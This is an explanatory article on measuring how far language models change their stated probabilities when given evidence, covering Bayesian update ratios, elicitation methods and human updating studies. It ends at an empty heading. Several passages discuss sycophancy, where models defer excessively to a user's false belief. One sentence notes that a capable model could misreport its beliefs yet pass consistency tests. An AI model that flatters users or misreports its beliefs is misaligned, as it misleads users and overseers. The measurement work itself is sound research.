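# Measuring whether a language model changes its beliefs by the right amount during a conversation

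## What it means for a belief change to have the right size

A language model's belief in a claim, as the word is used here, is only the probability of the claim obtained from the model's outputs. Belief updating is the change in that probability when new information enters the conversation, such as a document, a search result, a tool's output or a remark by the user. Researchers compare this change with the change that the information justifies, usually under Bayes' rule, which specifies how evidence should alter a probability. A model can err by abandoning a sound answer on weak evidence or by giving good evidence too little weight. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025), a framework for measuring how far models defer to users, uses "belief" in the same way and makes no assumptions about a model's internal states.

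### A worked case

Suppose a model is asked a question with two possible answers, A and B, and gives B a probability of 80%. Another source, which answers questions of this kind correctly 70% of the time, says A. What probability should the model now give B?

The 80% is the prior, the probability before the evidence. Expressed as odds, p/(1−p), it is 0.8/0.2, or 4 to 1 in favour of B. The evidence is the source's answer. If B is correct, the source says A only when it errs, which happens 30% of the time. If A is correct, the source says A 70% of the time. The likelihood ratio (how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false) is therefore 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. Bayes' rule in odds form is

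posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

and here it gives 4 × 0.43 = 1.71, which is a probability of 63%. This is the posterior, the probability after the evidence. The model should lose 17 percentage points of confidence and still answer B.

Natural logarithms turn the multiplication into a sum. Adding the log likelihood ratio of −0.85, which is the warranted update, to the prior log-odds of 1.39 gives posterior log-odds of 0.54. Independent pieces of evidence add up on this scale. If a second, independent source of the same quality also says A, the log-odds fall by another 0.85, the probability of B falls to 42%, and the model should switch to A. With one source and two options, an exact Bayesian keeps its answer as long as its confidence in that answer is higher than the source's accuracy.

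A source's accuracy alone determines the likelihood ratio when there are only two options. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) derives the general formula. If a source is right with probability r and spreads its errors evenly over the wrong options, its claim multiplies the odds of the proposed answer against any single alternative by r/(1−r) times the number of wrong options. A source that is right 70% of the time therefore warrants a factor of 7 with four options, compared with 2.3 with two. If all its errors fall on one tempting wrong answer, a report of that answer warrants a factor of only 2.3, even with four options.

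The right size of an update also depends on how much evidence the prior rests on. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias. An observer who starts out treating every possible bias as equally likely, and has seen k heads in n tosses, should expect heads next with probability (k+1)/(n+2). One head in two tosses gives 50%, and so do twenty heads in forty. One further head should move the observer who has seen two tosses to 60%, but the observer who has seen forty only to 51%. For the claim "the next toss is heads", that further head has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 for the first observer and 1.05 for the second. Anyone who measures an update on such a claim therefore has to know what evidence the model already had, as well as the probability it gave.

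### Why a count of changed answers misses the size

Many studies of how models respond to disagreement report only the share of answers that change. That share includes a fall in a model's confidence in a claim from 51% to 49%, but not a fall from 99% to 55%. Evidence that is only 1.08 times more probable if the claim is false than if it is true warrants the first fall, while the second requires evidence that is 81 times more probable.

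The count therefore depends on how many of the test questions the model is nearly undecided on. Evidence that halves the odds overturns every answer the model holds with less than 67% confidence and none that it holds with more. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, measured this dependence in ten frontier models on 240 short moral vignettes. They recorded a model's verdict, then asked again both with and without an added line in which the user states the opposite opinion. The line's effect on the share of changed verdicts was about 40 percentage points larger on vignettes where the model's repeated answers had split than on those where they had all agreed. For Claude Sonnet 5 the effect was 92 points on its ten split vignettes and 26 points over the whole set, so a different selection of vignettes would have given the same model a very different score. Changed verdicts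 do give some information about size on vignettes where the answers had all agreed, because an unsupported opinion that overturns a verdict the model had given 21 times out of 21 has probably changed the model's confidence a lot.

A count is more useful when the experimenter knows both the prior and the strength of the evidence. In an experiment of the same form as the worked case, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025, *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*) asked models which of two latitudes belonged to a city, then showed them the answer of a fictitious adviser model with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. By the shortcut above, a model should give in only when the adviser's accuracy exceeds its own confidence. When Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model from 2025, could not see its earlier answer, it usually gave in if its initial confidence was below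 77% and the adviser's stated accuracy was 50%, which is no better than a coin toss. That threshold rose to 92% for an adviser with 60% accuracy and 96% for one with 70%. These results show that the model over-updated, meaning that it moved further than the evidence warranted, but not by how much.

A belief can also change in the right direction by the wrong amount. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) used 240 pairs of a premise and a hypothesis. Each pair came with two extra sentences, one that human annotators judged to make the hypothesis more likely and one that they judged to make it less likely. All 15 model configurations in the main tests moved in the right direction on average, by 16 to 29 percentage points. The annotators did not record how much more or less likely each sentence made the hypothesis, so Jhang does not claim that the models moved too much or too little.

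### The update ratio and its scale

The update ratio is the observed change in belief divided by the warranted change. A value of 1 means the change was the right size, a value above 1 means over-updating, and a value between 0 and 1 means under-updating. A negative value means the belief moved in the wrong direction. When the evidence warrants no change, as with the coin-toss adviser, the ratio is undefined, so the experimenter has to report the raw change.

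The ratio also depends on whether the change is measured in percentage points or log-odds. Suppose the model's confidence in the worked case falls from 80% to 40%. It has moved 40 percentage points when 17 were warranted, a ratio of 2.4, and 1.79 in log-odds when 0.85 was warranted, a ratio of 2.1. The two ratios differ more near certainty. If the model starts at 99%, the same source warrants a fall to 97.7%, and a model that falls to 90% has a ratio of 6.9 in percentage points and 2.8 in log-odds.

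Log-odds are the better scale for most purposes, because a given likelihood ratio warrants the same shift from any prior. But near 0% or 100%, slightly rounding the measured probability can change the log-odds by more than the effect under study. A move from 99% to 99.9% is 2.3 units, more than the fall from 80% to 40%, and a stated 100% has no finite log-odds.

Kumaran and colleagues computed the ratio from probabilities for each trial. For Gemma 3 12B, it was 2.58 when the advice opposed the model's answer and 1.10 when the advice agreed with it. Using probabilities inflates the ratio for answers near certainty, where the denominator is only one or two percentage points, so 2.58 is not comparable to a ratio computed in log-odds. But the difference between opposing and supporting advice is too large to dismiss as an effect of the scale, and the threshold results support the same conclusion.

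*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) reports how newer models' log-odds change as pieces of scientific evidence accumulate. After sixteen pieces, Qwen3 without its reasoning mode had moved furthest towards the truth, by 4.37 decibels, and Claude Opus 5 had moved least, by 1.39. (A decibel is ten times the base-10 logarithm of the factor by which the odds change, so these are factors of about 2.7 and 1.4.) A model whose prior already reflects the facts in the evidence should move little when it sees them again, so this threefold difference doesn't rank the models. Ranking them would require dividing each model's change by the change warranted for that model, and we don't have the warranted changes.

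Correlation is a poor substitute for the ratio of observed to implied change. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) plots the observed changes in pretrained models' log-odds against the changes implied by the models' own likelihood ratios. For the largest Qwen 2.5 model tested, with just under 15 billion parameters, the correlation was 0.74 and the fitted line had a slope of 0.48. The model made larger changes where larger changes were due, but on average they were about half the implied size. Every model in the study had a slope below 1. The cause is unclear, though Imran and colleagues suspect that their evidence sentences contributed because they were much less probable as text than the claims.

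### Separate weights for the evidence and the prior

A single ratio cannot distinguish a reasoner who overreacts to evidence from one who holds the prior too lightly. Economists therefore use a form with two weights:

log posterior odds = evidence weight × log likelihood ratio + prior weight × log prior odds

In *Bayes rule as a descriptive model*, Grether (1980) tested psychologists' claim that people ignore base rates, meaning how common something is before any particular evidence comes in. His experiments confirmed the claim for subjects who were inexperienced or not financially motivated, but the results for the other subjects were less clear.

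Both weights are 1 for an exact Bayesian. An evidence weight below 1 means the reasoner responds too weakly to the evidence, and a weight above 1 means it responds too strongly. A prior weight below 1 means the earlier belief counts for less than it should, and at 0 the reasoner ignores it. A prior weight above 1 means the reasoner exaggerates what it already believed. In the worked case, with the prior at 80% for B, three reasoners would end up as follows.

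| Reasoner | Belief in B after the source says A | Belief in B after the source says B |
|---|---|---|
| Exact Bayesian (both weights 1) | 63% | 90% |
| Evidence weight 2, prior weight 1 | 42% | 96% |
| Evidence weight 1, prior weight 0.4 | 43% | 80% |

The two faulty reasoners look almost the same after opposing advice but differ after supporting advice, when the one who doubles the evidence overshoots and the one who discounts the prior does not move at all. Researchers who only contradict the model cannot tell these faults apart, and the faults need different remedies.

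Kawada and Kellis fitted a prior weight to nine language models on arithmetic questions in which an outside source proposed an answer. The weight lay between 0.20 and 0.65 in every model, so the models gave their initial views well under full weight once they had seen the proposed answer. It was higher when a user proposed the answer than when a tool returned the same value. For Gemma 3 12B, one control provides evidence against a constant discount of the prior as the cause of the asymmetry. When the adviser's answer was blanked out, the model's confidence stayed on average where it had started, whereas a constant discount would have moved it towards 50%. Kumaran and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to oversensitivity to contradiction. A discount that applies only when advice arrives would also fit, because it would add to the fall in confidence after opposing advice and reduce the rise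 after supporting advice.

The form extends to several sources. *Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams*, a study of people choosing between two diagnoses, fits separate weights for human advisers, AI advisers and the participant's private information, and multiplies each weight by the log-odds of that source's accuracy. It also fits a constant for bias. This was 0.20, so with perfectly balanced evidence participants would have chosen one of the two diseases about 55% of the time.

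### Fit with the world and fit with the model's other beliefs

The model's estimate of the source's reliability may differ from the source's actual 70% accuracy, so an update can be right by one measure and wrong by the other. Suppose the model, when asked, gives a 50% probability that the source would answer A if B were correct, and 60% if A were correct. With the 80% prior, Bayes' rule then gives a posterior of 77%. Moving to 77% would be coherent, meaning that the model's probabilities agree with one another under the rules of probability, but it would be too small an update for a source that is right 70% of the time. The source's record warrants a move to 63%, which would contradict the model's own stated likelihoods.

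Atwell and colleagues' main test checks whether a model's probabilities are coherent. They ask the model separately for its prior, for the probability of the evidence if the claim is true and if it is false, and for its posterior. They then compare that posterior with the one Bayes' rule gives from the other answers. The test doesn't require knowing the correct answers, so it works on moral judgments and on forecasts of how a conversation will end. But a model that assigns absurd probabilities to the evidence can still pass if its answers are consistent with each other.

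Errors in the prior also make it harder to judge the size of an update. Suppose a model is badly calibrated, so that answers it gives 80% confidence are correct only 60% of the time. Starting from 60%, the opposing source warrants a posterior of 39%. A model that falls from 80% to 40% has moved more than twice as far as its stated prior warrants, but it ends up almost exactly at the right confidence because the excessive update offsets the overconfident prior. Kumaran and colleagues guarded against this by first rescaling the model's confidence scores to match its accuracy as closely as possible on a large set of questions. Experimenters who skip that step may mistake a correction of the model's overconfidence for over-updating.

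### Judging by what was known at the time

If the correct answer in the worked case turns out to be A, the model that fell to 40% was closer to the truth than the model that fell to 63%, but it was still wrong to fall so far. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) states that whether an update is warranted depends on the support available when the model makes it. Good evidence sometimes points to a wrong answer, and an unsupported assertion is sometimes true, so judging an update by the outcome would score the model on information it could not have used.

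Outcomes can still show which update is better when there are many cases. If the 80% and the 70% are both accurate, B will be correct in about 63 of every 100 cases like this one. A model that makes the warranted update and assigns B a probability of 63% each time will have an average squared error of 0.23, compared with 0.29 for a model that assigns 40%. The warranted update has the lower average error even though it has the higher error in the roughly 37 of every 100 cases where B is wrong.

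This principle affects test design. In the main experiments of Shapira and colleagues, a source endorses a wrong answer to a question that the model would otherwise get right, and the prompt sometimes states how often that source has been correct before. Models follow the source more often as the stated accuracy rises. Scoring by outcome counts every one of those changes as a failure. But given the information in the prompt, following a source with a very good record may be the right response, and the model fails when it gives an assertion more weight than its support justifies. Shapira and colleagues define factual sycophancy as this kind of excessive deference to a user's false belief, so a model that moves a little towards a mistaken user is not necessarily at fault.

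### Where the standard comes from

To compute an update ratio, researchers need a warranted change to divide by, and they can get one in several ways. In artificial problems, such as the coin problem of Li and colleagues, they can compute the posterior exactly, but these problems are less realistic. When a prompt states how reliable a source is, as in the city experiment, they can get the likelihood ratio from that figure, provided the model has no reason to doubt it. Atwell and colleagues and Imran and colleagues use the model's own probabilities as the standard, which tests only coherence. For real events, researchers can use a crowd's judgment, although the crowd may also misjudge the news. Jhang describes EvolveCast, a 2025 test by Yuan and colleagues that compares a model's forecasts before and after a news item with those of the community on the forecasting site Metaculus at the same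 two moments. Finally, statistical tests over many updates need no reference posterior for any single case. They use the martingale property, which is that a rational reasoner's current belief equals the average of the beliefs it expects to hold later. If an observer can predict from a model's present probability which way it will move next, the model is making a systematic error. Researchers can detect this error even on questions that nobody can answer yet.

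## Reading a model's probability before and after the evidence

Calculating an update ratio requires two probabilities from the model, one from before it sees the evidence and one from after. Obtaining these probabilities is called elicitation. Different elicitation procedures can give different probabilities for the same claim, and an error in either probability becomes an error in the measured change.

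### Ways of obtaining a probability

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. If a multiple-choice question requires a single letter as its answer, the probabilities of the letters can serve as the model's belief. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) rescaled the probabilities of four answer letters to sum to 1 and compared this method with three others on 1,000 factual questions in each of seven languages. The token probabilities were the best calibrated, meaning that they agreed most closely with how often the answers were right. The frequency of an answer over repeated samples came second, verbal expressions such as "probably" third, and stated percentages last.

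Token probabilities are not always available. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) notes that most providers of commercial models expose probabilities for only the few most probable tokens. Answers longer than one token take more work to measure. To find the probability that a model answers "23", *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) multiplies the probability that the first digit is 2 by the probability that a 3 follows it. It counts "2" as an answer only if the model stops there, because otherwise the probability of "2" would include the probability of every number from 20 to 29. The same paper treats a result as unreliable if the visible answer tokens account for less than 90% of the total probability.

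Temperature scaling, a common correction, divides the log-odds by a constant chosen so that the probabilities match the model's accuracy on questions with known answers. This changes the measured size of an update. If the constant is 2, a raw fall of 1.7 in log-odds becomes 0.85, so a model that seemed to move twice as far as the worked case warrants has moved by the right amount. The constant should come from questions outside the test and be the same before and after the evidence.

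Rotating the order of the options corrects for a preference for a particular letter or position. Suppose listing an option first adds some amount to its log-odds and listing it second subtracts the same amount. Averaging the log-odds from the two orders then removes the preference. A constant preference also cancels when the experimenter subtracts the prior log-odds from the posterior log-odds, but the evidence may change the preference, so rotating the options both before and after the evidence is safer.

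Token probabilities are less informative when a model reasons in writing before it answers. The reasoning usually settles the answer first, so the answer token has a probability near 1 even if the model would reach a different answer on another attempt. Jhang found a similar problem in gpt-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025. When asked for five estimates, the model appeared to draft the numbers in prose and then copy them out in about three quarters of its replies, and the token probabilities for the copied numbers showed almost no uncertainty.

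Almost any model can state a percentage in a single reply, after as much reasoning as it needs. But these percentages tend to be high and round. In a 2024 study by Xiong and colleagues, cited by Jhang, they fell mostly between 80% and 100%, usually at a multiple of 5. A poorly calibrated model's update can still be measured accurately if the model overstates its log-odds by the same amount before and after the evidence, because the error cancels. If it doubles its log-odds, however, the measured update doubles too. In the comparison by Terranova and colleagues, instruction tuning, which trains a text predictor to follow requests, improved the calibration of stated percentages but worsened that of token probabilities.

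Stated numbers and token probabilities can lead to different conclusions about the same model. *Empirical Characterization of Inference-Time Elicited Probability Transformations in Large Language Models* (2026) applied both methods to GPT-5.2 on 30 hard science questions. The median of a coefficient fitted to the probabilities was about 1.06 with stated numbers and 0.80 with token probabilities. If an evidence weight or prior weight differed by that much, the same model could appear to follow Bayes' rule exactly under one method and to under-react under the other.

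An experimenter can also ask the same question many times and count the answers. If the model answers with one token, without reasoning and at the standard sampling temperature of 1, the count only estimates the token probability. Counting is more useful with reasoning models, because it averages over different lines of reasoning. But a precise estimate requires many samples. At a true frequency of 80%, 20 samples leave a standard error of 9 percentage points, or 0.56 in log-odds, which is two thirds of the update in the worked case. Reducing the log-odds error to 0.1 takes 625 samples, or about 2,100 if the true frequency is 95%.

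Counting a model's choices may also fail to measure its beliefs, since a model that is 70% sure of an answer may give that answer every time. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* asked Llama 3.3 70B, a model from 2024, to name one destination for an air traveller. The answers were concentrated on very few airports and differed greatly from the distribution the model gave when asked for probabilities. Raising the sampling temperature from 0.2 to 1.0, which makes the choice of tokens more random, barely reduced the difference.

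Another method is to ask for several estimates in one reply. In the version Jhang tested, the model lists five probabilities for the claim and weights each by how likely it thinks that estimate is. The experimenter then takes the weighted mean. This is meant to produce fewer extreme answers, but the rule for combining the estimates can greatly change the apparent update. On one item, the estimate to which Gemma 4 26B gave the most weight fell from 75% to 15%, a change of 2.8 in log-odds, while the weighted mean fell only from 50% to 33%, a change of 0.7.

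Finally, a second model can convert the wording of an ordinary reply into a probability. This measures what users see, but people disagree about what such wording means. Terranova and colleagues asked native speakers to mark the lowest and highest probability that each of 80 replies per language conveyed. The average interval was 23 points wide in English and 29 in Hindi. The best of three automatic converters looked up the most similar replies that people had already rated, and missed people's average rating by 7.5 points. A fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B missed it by 18. Even an error of 7.5 points is 0.3 in log-odds at 50%, so a single converted reply can reveal only a large update.

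Anyone who uses such a converter should test it on phrases that people have already rated. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) describes such a test, in which the model must turn eleven expressions, from "impossible" to "certain", into numbers between 0 and 100. The converter should also see only the reply, because if it sees the evidence, it may output its own estimate of the claim's probability.

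### The same conversation or separate copies

The simplest design is to ask the model for a probability, present the evidence, and ask again in the same conversation. The first answer is then in the model's context when it gives the second, so it may stay close to that number or calculate the posterior from it. Neither can happen in ordinary use, where nobody has asked for a prior.

Asking the question in a copy of the conversation avoids this problem. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) copy the dialogue after each turn, ask their question in the copy and continue the original without it. They used this method on a guessing game in which a model secretly picks one of ten items and answers yes-or-no questions about it. When the items were numbers, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, changed its choice on 43% of turns. The models tested reliably kept their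 choice only when the conversation stated it. A belief that isn't stated in the conversation may therefore differ from one copy to the next.

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, compared answers from separate conversations with answers from a single dialogue. They tested three rules of probability on forecasting questions:

- The probabilities of a claim and its negation should sum to 100%.
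- Two wordings of the same claim should receive the same probability.
- A claim should not receive a higher probability than a broader claim that includes it.

Each rule had ten scenarios, and the three models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and the older Qwen 2.5 32B. When each question was asked in a new conversation, almost every combination of model and rule produced violations in more than half of the scenarios. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, gave a 35% probability that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026 and an 88% probability that it would not. When the questions in a scenario were asked one after another in a single conversation, Gemini broke a rule in 10% of the scenarios and Gemma in only one of the 30.

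Filbry and colleagues infer that the models can apply the rules but lack a common set of beliefs that persists across conversations. Random variation probably also explains some of the violations. The models were sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which adds randomness to their answers, and the test counts any deviation as a violation, so 50% and 51% for a claim and its negation would fail. Each scenario for the third rule had six nested claims, so any of 15 pairs could be out of order. But noise of a few points can't easily explain a sum of 123%, as in the Taiwan example.

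The answers from a single dialogue are more coherent, but they aren't necessarily better measurements, because a model that can see its earlier 35% only has to subtract it from 100%. For measuring how a model responds to evidence, the better default is to use separate copies of the conversation, some ending just before the evidence and others just after it. This adds noise, but repetition averages that out, while it can't remove the influence of a visible prior. A single conversation suits tests of whether a model can correctly revise a probability supplied in the prompt, including the comparisons with a computed posterior in the same study.

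With reasoning models, the experimenter must also decide whether the copies should share the same reasoning. Sharing it measures the model's belief in one conversation, while having each copy reason afresh measures what the model tends to conclude from the same information. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about each case five separate times, then asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning.

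### Jhang's experiment with single sentences

In the experiment on premise-hypothesis pairs, Jhang obtained each probability in a separate call. The premise is an image caption, and the hypothesis is a further statement about the scene. The model first gave a prior for the hypothesis, and new calls then added either the sentence that strengthens the hypothesis or the one that weakens it. Jhang ran two small models, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-2-7B, locally on all 240 pairs. The other 13 configurations, which included GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash at two levels of reasoning effort, received 120 pairs each. Jhang planned 23,400 readings in total.

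The main measure is the average of the rise after the strengthening sentence and the fall after the weakening one. This equals half the distance between the two posteriors. The prior cancels out, so misreading it cannot affect the result. The 16 to 29 points of movement in the right direction were measured this way. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the movement was 25 points, from an average rise of 26 and an average fall of 25.

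Individual sentences often did not change the probability as expected. The two local models gave the same probability before and after 16% to 29% of the sentences, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so for 8% to 9%. Across the 15 configurations, between 5% and 25% of sentences moved the probability in the wrong direction. Many of these reversals were 10 points or less and could be noise. Some labels are also doubtful, since the people who checked the original dataset judged about 9% of the sentences labeled as weakening to be strengthening.

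Half of the calls with added evidence introduced it with "Here is something else you learned", and the other half with "Someone said that". The second wording reduced the average movement by 2 to 9 points in 13 configurations, but the test did not establish a reduction for gpt-oss-120b or Qwen3.5-4B. In the seven configurations that Jhang examined most closely, the second wording also made movements in the wrong direction more common, which would not happen if the models simply gave hearsay less weight. In one item about college football players, the weakening sentence said that the players were all 10 years old. Gemma 4 26B's probability fell from 80% to 0% when the prompt presented this as something learned, but rose to 100% when the prompt presented it as something someone said.

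Jhang suggests two possible reasons. People sometimes add "someone said" to show doubt, and models may have learned this use. Alternatively, models may treat the remark as an event in the scene and reason about why somebody would say it. The experiment used only one wording for each condition, so it cannot separate these explanations. It also cannot show whether the models discounted hearsay enough, because the prompt gives no information about the speaker's reliability.

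Asking for five weighted estimates made extreme answers, which Jhang defines as at most 5% or at least 95%, less common in every configuration. Its effect on movement varied much more between models.

| Model | Extreme answers, one estimate | Extreme answers, five estimates | Movement, one estimate | Movement, five estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 42% | 5% | 20 points | 6 points |
| Qwen3-8B (local) | 30% | 4% | 19 points | 11 points |
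| GPT-6.1 Sol | 25% | 14% | 25 points | 23 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 24% | 17.5% | 22 points | 22.5 points |

For the two small models, the method removes most of the extreme answers but also a large part of the response to evidence. Claude Sonnet 5.5 shows no measurable loss of response. In 14 of the 15 configurations, the estimate with the highest weight moved further than the weighted mean, so it is sensible to report both. Jhang noticed this pattern only after seeing the results, and it still needs a planned test.

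The smaller movement could mean that the small models became less sensitive to good evidence or that they stopped overreacting to it. Annotations of direction alone are not enough to tell which. That would require people to give probabilities for the same items before and after reading the same sentences.

### Rounding and ceilings

Jhang suggests that round numbers may explain many of the cases in which a model's stated probability did not change. If the prior and posterior both round to 70%, the stated probabilities do not show the update. Rounding also distorts the updates that do appear, because a model that states only multiples of 5 may have an unrounded probability up to 2.5 percentage points above or below the stated one.

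| Stated probability | Possible unrounded probability | Unrounded minus stated log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47.5% to 52.5% | −0.10 to +0.10 |
| 80% | 77.5% to 82.5% | −0.15 to +0.16 |
| 90% | 87.5% to 92.5% | −0.25 to +0.32 |
| 95% | 92.5% to 97.5% | −0.43 to +0.72 |
| 100% | 97.5% to 100% | undefined |

The evidence in the worked case should lower a model's log-odds by 0.85, whatever its prior. A model that starts at 60% should end at 39%, which it would state as 60% and then 40% if it rounds to the nearest 5%. The unrounded fall could then be anything from 0.60 to 1.02, which gives an update ratio between 0.7 and 1.2. A model that starts at 95% should end at 89%, which it would state as 95% and then 90%. The unrounded fall could then be anything from 0 to 1.72, so the ratio could be anywhere from 0, meaning the model ignored the evidence, to 2, meaning it gave the evidence double weight.

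A stated 100% is worse still, because supporting evidence cannot raise it. Opposing evidence can lower it, but the experimenter has to replace 100% with a slightly lower value, a step called clipping, to compute the change in log-odds. The chosen value largely determines the result. If the model falls from a stated 100% to 90% on the evidence of the worked case, the update ratio is 2.8 with clipping at 99%, 5.6 at 99.9% and 8.3 at 99.99%. There is no common convention for this value. In other kinds of calculation, Smolin and Wilder keep probabilities between 0.01% and 99.99%, while Filbry and colleagues use a lower limit of 0.0001%.

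The best protection is to choose items with priors between 20% and 80%. In that range, rounding to the nearest 5% shifts the prior's log-odds by less than 0.17, and moderately strong evidence will usually leave the posterior in a usable range too. The experimenter should select the items on a separate set of readings, because using the same noisy readings for both selection and measurement can bias statistical tests. With this restriction, the results will not show how the model treats claims it is nearly certain about.

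Each reading also needs repeating. When Jhang gave the models the same prompts twice, the two answers differed by an average of 9.6 points for the local Qwen3-8B and 2.3 points for GPT-6.1 Sol. If the errors are roughly normal and independent, the standard deviation for Qwen3-8B is about 8.5 points for a single reading and 12 points for the difference between two readings. That is too much noise to measure a warranted change of 17 points on a single item. Averaging ten readings before the evidence and ten after reduces the standard deviation of the change to 3.8 points.

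Repeating the question does not reduce rounding error if the model states 95% every time. If token probabilities are available and the model answers without reasoning, the experimenter can average all the numbers the model might have stated, weighted by their probabilities. This often recovers differences that are lost when only the most probable number is recorded. The experimenter should also choose the clipping rule before collecting data, report how many readings the rule changed, and check whether a different rule would change the conclusion.

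### Whether stated probabilities match the model's choices

A model's stated probability could be precise and repeatable but unrelated to anything else the model does. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether stated probabilities were related to decisions in four medical diagnosis tasks with 200 cases each. They used GPT-5 (at two levels of reasoning effort), DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout, all models from 2025. They asked each model for the probability that a patient had a condition and, in a separate conversation, asked it to diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to decide.

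Suppose a model gives every patient in two groups a 30% probability of having a condition but diagnoses it only in the first group. If the condition is more common in the first group, the model's decisions contain information that its stated probability leaves out. Yamin and colleagues found such information in all 16 combinations of model and task, though the amount was usually small. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the squared error in predicting the patient's true condition by an average of 5% to 6% for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 and 15% for Llama 4 Scout. Rounding may be part of the cause, because a model that states 30% for everything between 27.5% and 32.5% hides differences that could still affect its decisions.

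They also tested whether the decisions shifted consistently as the stated probability rose, without assuming anything about how the model values each outcome. The shift was clear in nine combinations. Six others were compatible with a consistent shift but did not establish a strict one, and Llama 4 Scout failed on the task about fever in children. A sufficiently capable model could misreport its beliefs and still pass both tests.

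Smolin and Wilder used a wider range of decisions and some newer models. They used 500 cases in each of three domains: screening for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in transcripts of the party game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. They asked nine models 16 questions about each case, three about how likely something was and 13 that called for a decision. They inferred a single number for each case from one group of answers and used it to predict the other group. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Using two numbers per case did not improve the predictions.

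In the best models, a single stated probability achieved more than 90% of the above-chance predictive performance of the whole set of answers, though it did much worse in weak models. This is good evidence that stated probabilities from capable models rank cases correctly. But an update ratio also depends on the distances between probabilities, which can be wrong even when the ranking is right.

The decisions provide a check on those distances. A researcher can tell a model to act if the probability is at least 33%, tell it that a missed case is twice as bad as a false alarm, or offer it a bet that wins two points or loses one. The model should use the same probability threshold in all three cases. Smolin and Wilder found that weaker models' thresholds varied with the framing and were often higher for bets. These differences largely disappeared in the strongest models. A weak model's stated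 log-odds may therefore move in the right direction but by an unreliable amount.

Both studies compare different cases, so they do not establish that a model's choices change with its stated probability when new evidence arrives. An experimenter can test this by offering the model the same bet in copies of the conversation from before and after the evidence. A bet that wins two points if the claim is true and loses three if it is false breaks even at a probability of 60%. A model whose stated probability falls from 80% to 40% should accept the bet before the evidence and decline it afterwards.

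## How far people over-update and under-update

In the 1960s, psychologists began measuring how people update their beliefs, and researchers who test language models have borrowed much of their method from that work. People update too much in some cases and too little in others, depending on the strength of the evidence, the number of possibilities and the question they have to answer.

### The bookbag experiment and conservatism

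In the classic experiment, a participant learns about two bags of poker chips, one with 70 red and 30 blue and the other with 30 red and 70 blue. The experimenter picks a bag by tossing a coin, draws one chip and shows it to the participant, who states the probability that it came from the mostly red bag. A red chip is evidence of the same strength as the source's statement in the worked case, so it should raise the probability from 50% to 70%, an update of 0.85 in log-odds.

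If the experimenter returns each chip before drawing the next, every red chip adds 0.85 to the log-odds and every blue chip subtracts the same amount. Eight red chips and four blue ones leave a surplus of four reds, which warrants a probability of 97%. Ward Edwards, who ran some of the early studies with Lawrence Phillips, described this case in 1968 and reported that people typically answered between 70% and 80%. Measured in log-odds, they made between a quarter and two fifths of the warranted update. Edwards called this under-updating conservatism.

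Later experiments mostly found the same thing. In 2019 the economist Daniel Benjamin surveyed the field, including about 500 experimental conditions from 21 papers on tasks of this type, with two possible states and two equally informative signals. He concluded that "underinference is by far the dominant direction of bias", and that it is more severe when the signals are stronger. But Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, point out that whenever participants in these papers saw a single signal, it was at least 60% accurate. The survey therefore could not show how people respond to a single weak signal.

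### Base-rate neglect

In the early 1970s, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found what looked like the opposite error. They gave participants short personality descriptions and asked how likely it was that each person was an engineer rather than a lawyer. They told some participants that the descriptions came from a group of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and told others that the group had 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. For any description, the odds that the person was an engineer should be 5.4 times as high in the first case as in the second, but participants gave nearly the same answers in both. They relied on the description and almost ignored how common engineers were in the group, an error called base-rate neglect.

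One person can show both conservatism and base-rate neglect, even though the first suggests that people cling to their priors and the second that they discard them. This is possible because conservatism means giving the evidence too little weight, while base-rate neglect means giving the prior too little weight. Suppose someone with an evidence weight of 0.7 and a prior weight of 0.5 sees a red chip. The table shows that person's answers for three different priors on the mostly red bag.

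| Prior | Exact Bayesian | Evidence weight 0.7, prior weight 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 37% | 47% |
| 50% | 70% | 64% |
| 80% | 90% | 78% |

At a prior of 50%, the log-odds are zero, so the prior weight has no effect and the update reflects only the person's conservatism. At 20%, the same person overshoots, with an update ratio of 1.5, even though they underweight the evidence. At 80%, they become less confident after seeing a chip that supports what they already believed. An experimenter who used only one of these priors could conclude that the person under-updates, over-updates or updates in the wrong direction, depending on which prior they used.

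### Weak evidence and strong evidence

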